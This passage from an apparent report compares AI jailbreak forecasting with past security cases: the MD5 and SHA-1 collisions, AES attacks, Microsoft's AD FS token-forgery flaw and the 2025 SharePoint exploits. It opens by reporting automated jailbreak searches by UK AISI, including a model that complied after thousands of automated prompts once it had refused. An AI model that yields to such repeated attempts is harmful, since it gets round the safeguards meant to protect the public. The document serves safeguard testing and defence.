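Automated search reduces the need for some new ideas, because a program that combines enough known tricks will sometimes find a combination that no person had thought of. FAR.AI's leaderboard relied on such combinations. In February 2026, UK AISI went further with an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its red team also uses automation in everyday testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that after one model refused a dangerous request, the team sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the model eventually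 complied.

Hours are a poor measure of effort for comparing human attackers with automated ones. In the bounty for Anthropic's production classifiers, people made about 114 attempts an hour. None of the 198,000 attempts produced a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as one in 66,000. People would need about 580 hours to make 66,000 attempts, while a program making ten a second would need less than two hours.

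This exaggerates the program's advantage if its attempts are less varied than a person's. OpenAI's huge automated search on GPT-5.6, for example, apparently did worse than UK AISI's testers. A program that sends 66,000 prompts also produces far more activity for account monitoring to detect, so a developer that bans attackers quickly can remove much of the benefit of speed. To make forecasts possible, testers should record the number of attempts, computing power and cost as well as hours.

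The attackers' tools will also keep improving after launch. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat UK AISI's hardest simulated network in its first round. Breaking into a network is a different skill from jailbreaking a model, but some of the improvement probably carries over. If better tools halve the effort every six months, an attack that takes 1,000 hours at launch will take 250 a year later, even if no one finds a new method. A forecast of *p* should therefore have an expiry date, and the developer should repeat it when a much stronger model becomes available to attackers.

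Developers can use the same programs before launch, and forecasts may help them allocate their effort. Jones and colleagues tested this by forecasting whether a fixed budget was better used on many prompts from a weaker attacking model or fewer from a stronger one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

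## MD5, SHA-1 and AES, what became of three incomplete attacks

Cryptographers usually publish an attack as soon as they make progress on it, with a date and an estimate of the work left, so their field has a long public record of what becomes of incomplete attacks. Partial attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 became complete after eight and twelve years, respectively, and a piece of spy software relied on a complete attack on MD5. Partial attacks on the cipher AES, published in 2009 and 2011, have led to no known practical break.

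### Hash functions, collisions and ciphers

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. MD5 hashes have 128 bits and SHA-1 hashes have 160. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash. Such a pair is called a collision, and a good hash function makes collisions too hard to find.

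Collisions matter because a digital signature covers a file's hash, not the file itself. Suppose Lantern's rival writes two contracts with the same hash, a fair one and one that hands over Lantern's business. Lantern signs the fair one, and the rival copies the signature onto the other, where it is equally valid. The rival has to prepare both contracts in advance. Matching a contract that Lantern has already signed is much harder, and nobody can do it in practice, even for MD5.

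Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^64 calculations for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. Each drop of one in the exponent halves the work. Cryptographers count any faster method as an attack, even if it needs more computation than anyone could carry out.

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. AES, a cipher the US government adopted in 2001, protects most web traffic and stored data. Its keys have 128, 192 or 256 bits, and trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 attempts.

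### MD5, from a warning to a collision

In 1996, when MD5 was the most widely used hash function, Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency found a partial collision in it. Dobbertin's *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* (1996) explains that MD5 processes a file in blocks, and the calculation for each block starts from the result of the one before. The first block starts from a value fixed by the standard. Dobbertin could produce a collision in about ten hours on an ordinary PC, but only from a different starting value, and a collision in MD5 itself had to start from the standard one.

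Dobbertin thought this last step would take hard work but expected somebody to manage it. He had good reason, because the same techniques had just broken MD4, MD5's predecessor. When only partial attacks on MD4 were known, its designer, Ron Rivest, had described it as "at the edge", and Dobbertin applied the phrase to MD5. He advised engineers to stop building MD5 into new signature systems and to use SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160 instead.

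The company for which Rivest had designed MD5 largely agreed. Its research arm, RSA Laboratories, published Robshaw's *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5* (1996) that November. Robshaw wrote that there was "no telling how much time or effort" the missing step might require, but that it was prudent to expect full collisions soon. According to Robshaw, existing signatures were safe, as were uses of MD5 that did not depend on collisions being hard to find, and companies could replace MD5 elsewhere in their normal product releases.

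This was sound advice, and its technical claims have held up well. But it included no deadline, so a company could agree with all of it and still be using MD5 in signatures ten years later, as several were.

A team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced the full collision in August 2004. Their method used two consecutive blocks, the first to create a small difference between the files and the second to cancel it, and it worked from any starting value. It did not supply the step missing from Dobbertin's attack, so he had been right that MD5 would fall but not about how. *MD5 Someday*, a paper written soon afterwards, argued that the result should not have surprised anyone, because Dobbertin's work had made it clear almost a decade earlier that a full collision was coming.

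### The forged certificate authority

The 2004 attack was complete as mathematics but still incomplete as a way of doing harm. The two colliding files had to begin identically, and the attacker had little control over the part that differed. In 2005 researchers used the method to make two website certificates with the same signature, but both named the same owner, so a criminal would have gained little. (A certificate is a file in which a company that browsers trust, a certificate authority, vouches for a website's identity.)

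Marc Stevens removed this restriction in 2007 with a "chosen-prefix" collision, in which the two files can begin however the attacker likes. The attacker still had to predict the serial number and exact dates that the authority would put in the certificate, which people thought would be hard.

For *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted and found that 9,000 had MD5 signatures. Six authorities had issued such certificates that year, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those in the sample. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer confirmed the order, so the serial number and time of issue were fairly easy to predict.

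The team used a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and spent $657 on certificates. Their first three attempts failed because of timing problems, such as other customers' orders, but they succeeded on the fourth weekend. The resulting certificate made them a certificate authority, so they could impersonate any secure website, even one whose own certificate used a stronger hash function. They had dated it to August 2004 so that browsers would reject it as expired if anybody stole it.

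Stevens reported that all the affected authorities moved to safer functions within hours of the team's presentation on December 30, 2008. They had put off the change for more than four years after the first full collision. The speed of the switch suggests that, for them at least, difficulty was not the main reason for the delay.

A better explanation is that delay had not harmed the authorities. Each warning came with the correct assurance that nobody was in immediate danger. The people at risk were mostly users of other companies' websites, so an authority that switched early would have paid for the change while others got most of the benefit.

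### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, spy software that could disguise itself as a Windows update. It carried a valid signature that appeared to come from Microsoft. The attackers had obtained the signature by making an MD5 collision with a certificate from Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing Service, which companies used to authorise remote access to their computers.

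After the 2008 demonstration, Microsoft barred outside certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures, starting January 15, 2009. According to CWI (2012), the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, Microsoft overlooked its own licensing service. The forged certificate dates from February 2010, 13 months after the ban took effect, and no one exposed it for more than two years.

MD5 was only one of the weaknesses that Flame exploited. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) reports that the licensing service issued certificates that could sign software, an ability its customers did not need. On versions of Windows older than Vista, attackers could have misused these certificates without a collision. Newer versions rejected them because of one field, which the collision let the attackers remove. The service's serial numbers were also predictable, as RapidSSL's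 had been. Anthropic's severity scale treats open findings that combine into something worse as a reason to raise a score, and Flame is a real example of such a combination.

The attackers had also done their own research. Stevens had published the code for his attack in June 2009, believing that MD5 signatures were no longer allowed. He at first assumed that Flame's developers had used it, but his analysis showed an entirely new variant, which CWI thought might have been in development before his code came out. Anyone relying on published papers in 2009 would have known that the attack was possible, but not about any separate version being built.

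Within a week of the announcement, Microsoft had invalidated every past and present certificate authority connected with the licensing service, not just the certificates that Flame used. The replacement certificates used SHA-1, which NIST had already deprecated. But Windows no longer trusted the new certificates for signing software, so a collision would have gained an attacker much less.

### SHA-1 and the price of a collision

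The warning about SHA-1 came in February 2005, when Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) showed how to find a collision in fewer than 2^69 calculations, about 2,000 times faster than brute force. Bellovin (2005) noted in *SHA-1 cracked*, a cryptography mailing list discussion, that NIST had said only a week earlier that there were no successful attacks on SHA-1.

Nobody could yet run the attack, which needed 2^69 calculations. In the same discussion, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2005) pointed out that if Wang had been able to do that many, she could have broken MD5 by brute force, without a clever method. On another list, Gell (2005) passed on Schneier's estimate that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could find a collision in 56 hours. Over three years, that machine would find about 470 collisions, at $53,000 to $81,000 each before running costs.

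Schneier told reporters that cryptographers had known the SHA-1 attack was coming, "but not this soon or this severe", according to eWeek's *New Research Casts Doubts About SHA-1's Effectiveness*. He saw no cause for ordinary users to panic. But in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, Schneier (2005) also quoted "Attacks always get better; they never get worse", which he called an old saying inside the National Security Agency.

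That August, Wang's team announced an improved attack that needed about 2^63 operations. Schneier wrote in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (2005) that writing working software would "uncover hidden problems with the attack, and illuminate hidden improvements". In 2009 three cryptographers announced an attack of about 2^52 operations, then withdrew it because their estimate was wrong. The saying that attacks never get worse is true of attacks that work, but a claimed attack can turn out to be weaker than announced.

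In *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (2012), Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, of when a SHA-1 collision would become affordable. Walker started from an attack by Stevens that was expected to take 2^60 SHA-1 operations, and assumed that each took 2^14 processor cycles, or 2^74 in total. A server could do about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. At about $350 a year to rent a server, that came to $2.77 million. Walker assumed that rents would stay the same while computing power doubled every 18 months.

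The table compares the forecast with later estimates. Walker gave figures for 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021, and the 2017 and 2020 figures follow from the same doubling rate.

| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | None |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (estimate) |
| 2017 | About $280,000 | About $110,000 at the cheapest cloud prices |
| 2020 | About $70,000 | $11,000 (estimate) |
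| 2021 | $43,000 | None |

The price forecast was too high every time, by a factor of about six to nine in 2015, 2.5 in 2017 and six in 2020. It was more accurate about timing. Walker's method gives a price of $110,000 in 2019, about two years after somebody found a collision for roughly that much.

In Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, Schneier explained the gap by saying that the old estimate had allowed for faster computers but not for advances in the attack, which are not predictable. That explains only part of the gap. The 2017 collision took about 2^63 SHA-1 operations, roughly eight times as many as Walker had assumed and about what Wang's team had announced in 2005. The researchers made up for the extra operations by adapting the attack to graphics processors, which do such calculations much more cheaply than ordinary servers.

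Walker had warned that graphics processors, custom hardware and better cryptanalysis would all lower the cost of the attack. Readers of Schneier's blog found other errors within hours. One pointed out that SHA-1 took about 2^8 cycles per block on a recent Intel chip, which would make the attack 64 times cheaper. Another said that the servers Amazon rented at that price had about a tenth of the computing power Walker supposed, which would make it ten times more expensive. With both corrections, the forecast for 2015 drops from $700,000 to about $110,000. Researchers in 2015 estimated almost exactly that amount, but the match was partly luck because the forecast also used the wrong number of operations.

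### The proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, required authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on January 1, 2016. On October 2, 2015, Rick Andrews of Symantec proposed allowing them for one more year if they expired by the end of 2016. Microsoft, Entrust and Trend Micro supported the proposal. Andrews (2015) wrote in *Ballot 152* that a very small number of very large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and could not finish in time. Andrews acknowledged that the extension would give attackers more time, but argued that random serial numbers already guarded against the method used on RapidSSL.

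Six days later Stevens and two colleagues published a "freestart" collision for SHA-1, which they had found in about ten days on 64 graphics processors. Like Dobbertin's result, it did not begin from the standard starting value. It was weaker than Dobbertin's in one way, because its two inputs began from slightly different values. Dobbertin had written that such results for MD5 did not by themselves bring anyone closer to a real collision.

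The freestart collision still let the researchers measure how fast their method ran on real hardware. From this they projected that a full collision would take 49 to 78 days on 512 graphics processors and cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time.

On the day of publication, a Forum member asked whether Ballot 152 was dead yet. Abalea (2015), in *The Shappening*, replied that some people could still argue for a small margin of safety, because of the starting value or because forging a certificate takes a chosen-prefix collision, which is harder. But getting rid of MD5 had taken at least seven years after the first public collisions, and Abalea wanted the Forum to do better this time. Symantec and its supporters withdrew the proposal on October 12. Their message didn't explain why, but the reason was very probably the new cost estimate.

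Some customers still wanted an exception. A week later, Coclin (2015), also writing about Ballot 152, explained that some large systems used these certificates outside web browsers and that their owners needed more time to change hardware and software.

Withdrawing the proposal was the right decision on the evidence the Forum's members had. The extra year might have done no harm, since the first public collision came in February 2017, about eight weeks after the last of these certificates would have expired, and was not the kind that can forge a certificate. But the members could not have known that, and Flame had shown that the first person to complete an attack may not publish it. The withdrawal also put the burden on customers who had been slow to upgrade rather than on everyone who relied on certificates.

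Methics' *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated* pointed out that the full collision, by researchers at CWI and Google, confirmed the estimate of about $100,000. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) found in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* that SHA-1 was still widely used six years after NIST deprecated it. They said much of the industry's reluctance to replace it came from the belief that finding an actual collision was impractical.

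In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, the kind of collision that had made the forged certificate authority and Flame possible. They estimated that repeating it would cost $45,000 and that an ordinary collision would cost $11,000, according to Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020). Their first attempt had cost about $75,000. The step from an ordinary collision to a chosen-prefix one took about three years for SHA-1, as it had for MD5.

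### AES, where the attacks stalled

AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published a related-key attack on all 14 rounds that took about 2^99.5 steps, instead of the 2^256 needed to try every key. The theoretical improvement was far larger than Wang's on SHA-1, and it made the longest key weaker than the shortest one in the related-key setting.

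The setting was unusual, however. In a related-key attack, the attacker must get the victim to encrypt data under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen. Well-designed systems generate each key at random, so an attacker cannot arrange this. The attack also needed too many steps to be practical. A trillion machines, each doing a billion steps a second, would have taken about 28 years.

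A follow-up that year looked more alarming. Biryukov, Khovratovich and three other cryptographers used related keys to break 10 of the 14 rounds in about 2^45 steps, few enough to be practical. Schneier advised designers of new systems to choose 128-bit keys over 256-bit ones, though he saw no reason for existing users to change. His advice was easy to follow, since encryption is also faster with the shorter key. But nobody has extended the practical attack to all 14 rounds, and the US government now requires 256-bit keys for its most sensitive data.

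The 2011 attack, by Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger, needed no related keys and worked on every version of AES. It reduced the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2^128 to about 2^126.1, a factor of nearly four. The trillion machines would take about 2.9 billion years instead of 10.8 billion. The attack is essentially a more efficient way of trying every key, and later refinements have reduced the work only slightly further.

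AES was still the standard cipher in December 2026, and no practical attack on the full version appears to have become public. This record is somewhat less reassuring now that AI systems have recently helped to find new results in cryptography. Nearly all of it comes from human research, so it is little guide to what a large automated search might find in the next few years. An attack would still have to improve by an enormous factor before it threatened anyone.

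### What observers could have known

At the time, the best clue to whether an attack would become practical was what the attacker still lacked. After 2005, someone attacking SHA-1 mainly lacked computing power, which was getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate. By 2002, volunteers in a public contest had searched most of 2^64 possible keys. An attack of 2^69 steps needed only five more doublings of computing power, which would take seven and a half years at one doubling every 18 months. By the same crude measure, the related-key attack on AES was about 53 years away, and the 2011 attack about 93.

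After 1996, finding a full collision for MD5 still required a new idea. Nobody could predict when someone would have it, and Robshaw sensibly did not try. The first full collision came eight years after the partial one for MD5 but only 16 months after it for SHA-1, even though Dobbertin's partial collision for MD5 was the stronger result. It is similarly hard to forecast when someone will find the idea needed to complete an attack on an AI model.

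Observers could also see whether a technique was still producing results. Dobbertin had used his to defeat one related function after another within about a year, while the 2011 attack on AES was close to the limit of its approach.

None of these clues was reliable. Robshaw's bulletin also covered MD2, another function, where the only remaining obstacle to a full collision was a checksum that MD2 adds to the end of each file. Robshaw expected collisions for both MD5 and MD2, but the best published collision attack on MD2 is still barely faster than brute force. Anyone reading about the two attacks in 1996 would have had trouble guessing which would succeed.

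An attacker's lack of access can also be weak protection, because somebody else may supply the access by accident. RapidSSL did so by numbering its certificates in order. Related keys have caused serious security failures too, though not for AES. The designers of WEP, an early security system for Wi-Fi, built each key from a fixed secret and a short number that anyone could read. In 2001 cryptographers showed how to recover the secret from such keys, and attackers were soon breaking into wireless networks. A related-key attack is harmless only if every engineer who uses the cipher avoids this kind of mistake.

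### Where AI safeguards differ

MD5 is a fixed mathematical function, so an attack that works once will always work, and attacks on it could only get better. A developer that hosts its own model can retrain a classifier in days, after which an attack that used to work may fail. But attackers can reuse the ideas behind a blocked attack, as UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests, and a narrow fix may block only the reported attack, as Microsoft's fix for SharePoint did in 2025.

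Replacing MD5 also meant changing software that thousands of organisations controlled, and even Microsoft lost track of where it was using MD5. An AI developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, so it has much less excuse for leaving a known weakness open for years. But it can only respond to an attack it has noticed, and the Flame malware went unnoticed for more than two years.

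Cryptographers can measure progress far more precisely than testers of AI safeguards can. SHA-1's designers intended a collision to take 2^80 steps, so cryptographers knew in 2005 that it had fallen short of its specification, long before anyone could exploit the failure. Anthropic's expectation that Fable 5's classifiers would withstand several days of expert attack was much vaguer. Anyone can also check a collision in seconds by computing two hashes, whereas judging whether a jailbroken model's answer would help an attacker takes an expert.

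The timescales also differ. Eight years passed between Dobbertin's warning and the first MD5 collision, whereas UK AISI's attack on Fable 5 advanced within days. Anthropic released the model's successor three months later. An attack on a hosted model has to succeed before the developer retires it, and many will not succeed in time. Attackers have no such deadline for a model with published weights because, like MD5, it stays the same after publication.

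## Microsoft's login server flaw, dismissed because it needed prior access

Some attacks are incomplete only because the attacker must first break in somewhere else. Microsoft had a weakness of this kind in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), software that lets a company's staff log in once to use many online services. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, said he warned the company about it for several years. Microsoft declined to treat it as a flaw because an attacker would need control of a customer's own server. In the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in late 2020, Russian intruders had that control at several organisations and used the weakness to reach those organisations' cloud accounts.

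### One login for many services

Suppose Lantern has a login server in its office and keeps its email, accounts and stage designs with three cloud companies. An employee logs in to the office server in the morning. When she opens her email, the server sends the email company a token, a signed statement of who she is. The email company checks the signature and lets her in without asking for a password.

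The signature depends on a secret key held on the server in Lantern's office. An intruder who takes over the server can copy the key and sign tokens in the name of anyone at Lantern. The cloud companies will accept these tokens and give the intruder access to Lantern's data, because they rely on Lantern to check identities. The forged tokens work even if Lantern also requires a code sent to the employee's phone, and they still work after she changes her password. They are also hard to detect, since the intruder looks like an ordinary member of staff.

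Microsoft did not invent this arrangement. The tokens follow an open standard called SAML, which other companies' login products and cloud services use too.

### Harris's warnings

ProPublica published Harris's account in June 2024. In 2016 he was investigating a break-in at a large technology company and began testing which products the intruders could have misused. After months he reported the AD FS weakness to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides whether the company will fix reported weaknesses. Harris said the centre declined to act because attackers would first have to get into a customer's server. Its staff considered that step the "security boundary" and did not count the later move into the cloud as crossing another.

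The term had no formal definition at the time, according to former employees, and some outside researchers had T-shirts made to mock it. The former employees told ProPublica that the centre was understaffed, received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and routinely used the term to reject them.

Harris then proposed a workaround to the team that managed the login products. Customers could turn off "seamless" single sign-on, which would make staff log in a second time to reach the cloud, so a forged token would no longer be enough. He said everyone "violently agreed" that the problem was huge and "violently disagreed" that Microsoft should move quickly.

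By Harris's account, a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that the workaround would upset the federal government, whose employees had to log in with smart cards that would stop working for cloud services. The workaround could also hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and would remove an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to log in twice. Harris recalled the manager calling the choice "a business decision, not a technical one".

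The smart card problem was a good reason not to force the change on everyone, but a weaker reason not to tell customers they had the choice. When Harris privately told the New York Police Department, the department turned the feature off. Microsoft did not recommend the workaround to customers in general until after the SolarWinds attack.

Other people confirmed parts of this account. Nick DiCola, then Harris's manager, said that he had sent Harris to the response centre and that the race to win new markets drove the product teams' decisions. Three former colleagues, whom ProPublica did not name, remembered Harris complaining at the time that the product team would not act. Matthew Fraser, a senior technology official at the police department, confirmed his meeting with Harris. Harris and other former employees said that Microsoft's leadership badly wanted the Pentagon contract.

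The claim that the contract and the rivalry with Okta affected the AD FS decision rests on Harris's memory of what the manager told him. The wording of the response centre's refusal also rests on his memory. Harris left Microsoft in frustration and now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. The manager did not return ProPublica's calls. Microsoft did not dispute the details, but that does not confirm them.

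By its own account, Microsoft knew about the technique from November 2017, three years before the SolarWinds campaign was discovered. The case against its decision therefore does not depend on the disputed motive or on whether Harris warned anyone in 2016.

### From a published technique to an espionage campaign

That month the security company CyberArk published a description of the attack and a tool that carried it out. In *Golden SAML*, Reiner (2017) warned that the attack would be extremely difficult to detect if done correctly. He recommended monitoring the login server's account more closely and regularly replacing the signing key, neither of which would have required staff to log in twice. CyberArk also sold a product to protect such keys, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger.

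After publication, attackers could read about the technique and download the tool, which largely removed the objection that a warning would alert them. Harris said he raised the issue again and got the same answers. In 2018 he and a colleague realised that a forged token also bypassed any extra login checks, and he said the response centre again declined to act. Researchers from Mandiant, another security company, demonstrated an attack on AD FS at a conference in March 2019 and released their own tools. Mandiant said it had told Microsoft beforehand.

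The Russian campaign came to light in late 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered intruders in its own network. They had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, and the update reached more than 17,000 customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) that the attackers may have used up to a dozen ways of getting into networks, including guessing common passwords. The White House estimated that they had compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

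Microsoft identified 60 customers whose data the attackers had probably accessed, and found forged tokens in about nine of those cases (15%). In the others, the attackers obtained cloud credentials in different ways, so fixing AD FS would not have stopped the campaign. But the share of victims is a poor measure of the damage, because some held much more sensitive information than others. ProPublica reported that the intruders used the AD FS flaw to take data from the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and to get into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts.

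The 15% may also be too low for the whole campaign. Smith testified that Microsoft could see the intruders only when they moved into its own cloud, and warned that studying only the victims it had identified would introduce selection bias.

### The case for a rule

Anyone who controls the server that verifies the identities of a company's staff can use it to verify anyone. An administrator can also read files, disable security software and create new accounts. If Microsoft treated everything an intruder could do with an administrator's powers as a separate flaw, the list would be very long, and software updates could not fix most of the flaws without removing powers that real administrators need.

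Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* applies this reasoning to an administrator who finds a new way to change the permissions on a file. The new method does not count as a vulnerability, because the administrator could already change those permissions. The definition also excludes problems caused by following "imperfect but widely accepted standards", which would cover SAML.

Outsiders mostly agreed with the classification. Reiner wrote that the technique was "not a vulnerability per se" and compared it to an older attack that software makers don't fix because it also requires administrator access. Before publishing, CyberArk described the weakness in a private chat of about ten researchers, including at least one from Microsoft, and the others asked why it mattered.

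A company that receives thousands of reports also has to decide which to address first. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021), Microsoft explained that it gave priority to the ways attackers first get in, because attackers were already using these against customers and each could lead to many kinds of harm. An intruder who never reaches the login server cannot use its key. Microsoft also had no sign that anyone was using the technique. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, a lobbyist for the company told Senator Ron Wyden that the technique "had never been used in an actual attack" before SolarWinds.

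Microsoft (2018) eventually published formal criteria for Windows so that researchers would know what to expect. To meet them, a weakness must violate the goal of a security boundary or security feature and be sufficiently severe. If it fails either test, Microsoft considers fixing it only in the next version of Windows, though it can make exceptions. A written rule like this is much better than an undefined phrase because researchers can check how the company applied it and dispute the result.

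### Steps judged one at a time

Even a well-defined rule can fail if it has reviewers judge each step of an attack in isolation. Suppose Lantern receives two reports in the same week. One tester has found a way into the office server, which holds nothing valuable. Another can use control of that server to gain access to every stage design in the cloud. A reviewer rates the first report as minor because there is nothing worth stealing on the server, and the second as minor because nobody can get into it. Each rating is reasonable without the other report, but a rival with both methods could steal every design.

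Microsoft uses the same reasoning in its published criteria, where it states that bypassing a secondary defence "by itself does not pose a direct risk", because the attacker also needs another vulnerability or a trick such as deceiving a user. That is true, but attackers look for the other vulnerability. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it dismissed a bypass of the model's refusals because the classifier still worked, and a bypass of the classifier because the model still refused.

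Attackers often gained the access they needed to exploit the AD FS flaw through products and habits that Microsoft did not control. Microsoft could not inspect every update that SolarWinds sent out, or stop every customer from choosing a weak password. With perhaps a dozen ways in, some were bound to stay open. Giving priority to the entry points was sensible, but it did not justify leaving the AD FS flaw unfixed.

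The effects of the two kinds of protection multiply. Suppose 10,000 companies use the login server and intruders reach it at 5% of them in a year, exposing the cloud data of 500 companies. If better protection at the entry points halves break-ins, 250 companies are still exposed. If half of all the companies also adopt a workaround that stops forged tokens, the number falls to 125. A reviewer who dismisses the flaw because the attack "requires prior access" is in effect treating the 5% as zero.

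Microsoft's example of the administrator suggests a better test, which is to compare what the attacker can do before and after the step. An administrator who changes a file's permissions in a new way gains nothing, while an intruder on Lantern's office server gains access to all the company's cloud services, including those that other companies run. Reiner also noted that the attacker needed control only of the account that ran the login server, not of the customer's whole network. The precondition was therefore easier to meet than "full compromise" suggests.

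Microsoft could reasonably argue that the weakness wasn't a bug, because the server was supposed to have this power. Its president did say that the forged tokens "worked as intended". But customers had been choosing the cloud partly because Microsoft told them it was safer than their own servers, and many would have wanted to know that one of those servers could be used to get into it.

The rule also used a single test to decide both whether to issue a security update and whether to give customers guidance. Under the 2018 criteria, a weakness that fails the test gets neither by default. Microsoft could not easily have issued an update for AD FS, because the software was following the standard, but it could have issued guidance quickly. Its disclosure policy made guidance less likely. Microsoft told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it typically keeps a vulnerability's details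 private until an update is ready, unless attacks are already under way, so if no update is coming, customers may get no warning until somebody attacks them.

The lack of known attacks was also weak evidence of safety, because forged tokens leave so little trace. The tools released by CyberArk and Mandiant made the attack much easier to carry out, but it still required the same prior access. Under a rule that considers only that requirement, the decision is the same before and after such a release.

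### Testimony and later changes

In his Senate testimony and written answers in 2021, Smith said the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. The statement was correct under Microsoft's definition, which excludes weaknesses in accepted standards, but a customer who had lost data through AD FS could easily have found it misleading. Microsoft also wrote that its security staff learned of the technique "at precisely the same time" as everyone else, when CyberArk published it. Harris contradicts this, as does CyberArk, which said it had contacted Microsoft staff before publication.

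Smith appeared before the House Committee on Homeland Security on the day ProPublica published its investigation. The hearing, recorded in the committee's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), was about a different breach, in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email in 2023 using tokens forged with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. Representative Seth Magaziner asked Smith whether he now agreed that his earlier testimony was incorrect. Smith replied that he had not yet had a chance to read the article. ProPublica had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier. Later in the hearing, Smith called the problem a security vulnerability in "the entire industry standard". Microsoft had avoided the word "vulnerability" when describing its own product.

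Smith also said Microsoft had appointed deputy security chiefs across its divisions and was adding security to every employee's twice-yearly review. The company would base a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses on security. Smith guessed that this part made up 15% to 20% of their cash pay, so security would determine roughly 5% to 7% of that pay. Magaziner suggested letting the company reclaim bonuses, because a security failure may not become known for years. That would suit a case like AD FS, where three years passed between the published warning and the discovery of the attacks.

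Harris had complained that Microsoft had nobody like an inspector general whom employees could go to with serious concerns. When Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for an ombudsman, Smith pointed to the deputy security chiefs. They may well help, but Smith also told the committee that attackers "look for the seams between the silos", and a deputy in each division could still judge that division's products in isolation.

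In 2017, Microsoft had promised Harris a long-term replacement for AD FS, which it began offering in 2022. Its criteria for issuing Windows security updates have changed less. A revision in October 2024 added security boundaries, but by default Microsoft still does not issue updates for secondary defences that an attacker can exploit only with the help of another weakness.

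## SharePoint in 2025, a fix that covered only the reported attack

In July 2025 Microsoft released a fix for two flaws in SharePoint, its software for storing and sharing documents, but the fix blocked little more than the attack a researcher had demonstrated in May. Within ten days, hackers were breaking into SharePoint servers around the world. Microsoft soon replaced the fix, and outside researchers found that changing a single character could get past the original.

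### From a contest to mass attacks

On May 16, 2025, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa of the Vietnamese company Viettel Cyber Security took over a SharePoint server at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. He combined two flaws, one that let him skip the login and one that let him run his own code on the server. He won $100,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day Two Results* (2025). The flaws affected servers that customers ran themselves but not the version that Microsoft hosts.

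Microsoft released its fix on July 8, 53 days later. Somebody already knew about the flaws by then, since Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first apparent attempts to use them to July 7. Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* reports that Microsoft investigated whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through its programme for alerting security companies early.

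The first confirmed wave of attacks came on July 17 and was probably a test. A much more successful one followed the next day, according to Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025). Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, which was installing ransomware by July 18. On July 19 Microsoft warned customers that attackers were using an unpatched variant of one of the July flaws. GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025) preserves the first version of this warning. Microsoft began releasing emergency updates on July 20 and had covered all supported versions by July 21.

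Eye Security, a Dutch company, scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between July 18 and 23. It found 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries, according to its *SharePoint Attacks* (2025). Governments accounted for 30% of the infections and education for 13%. US victims reportedly included federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). The true total was probably higher, because many attacks left no trace a scan could detect, as Eye Security's chief hacker said in Pakistan Today's *Cyber campaign hits 400 firms using Microsoft SharePoint* (2025).

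Infections kept rising after the emergency updates. Some organisations had not installed them, and an update does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The attackers had also stolen secret keys from the servers and could use them to get back in until the servers' owners replaced the keys.

### Why the first fix was too narrow

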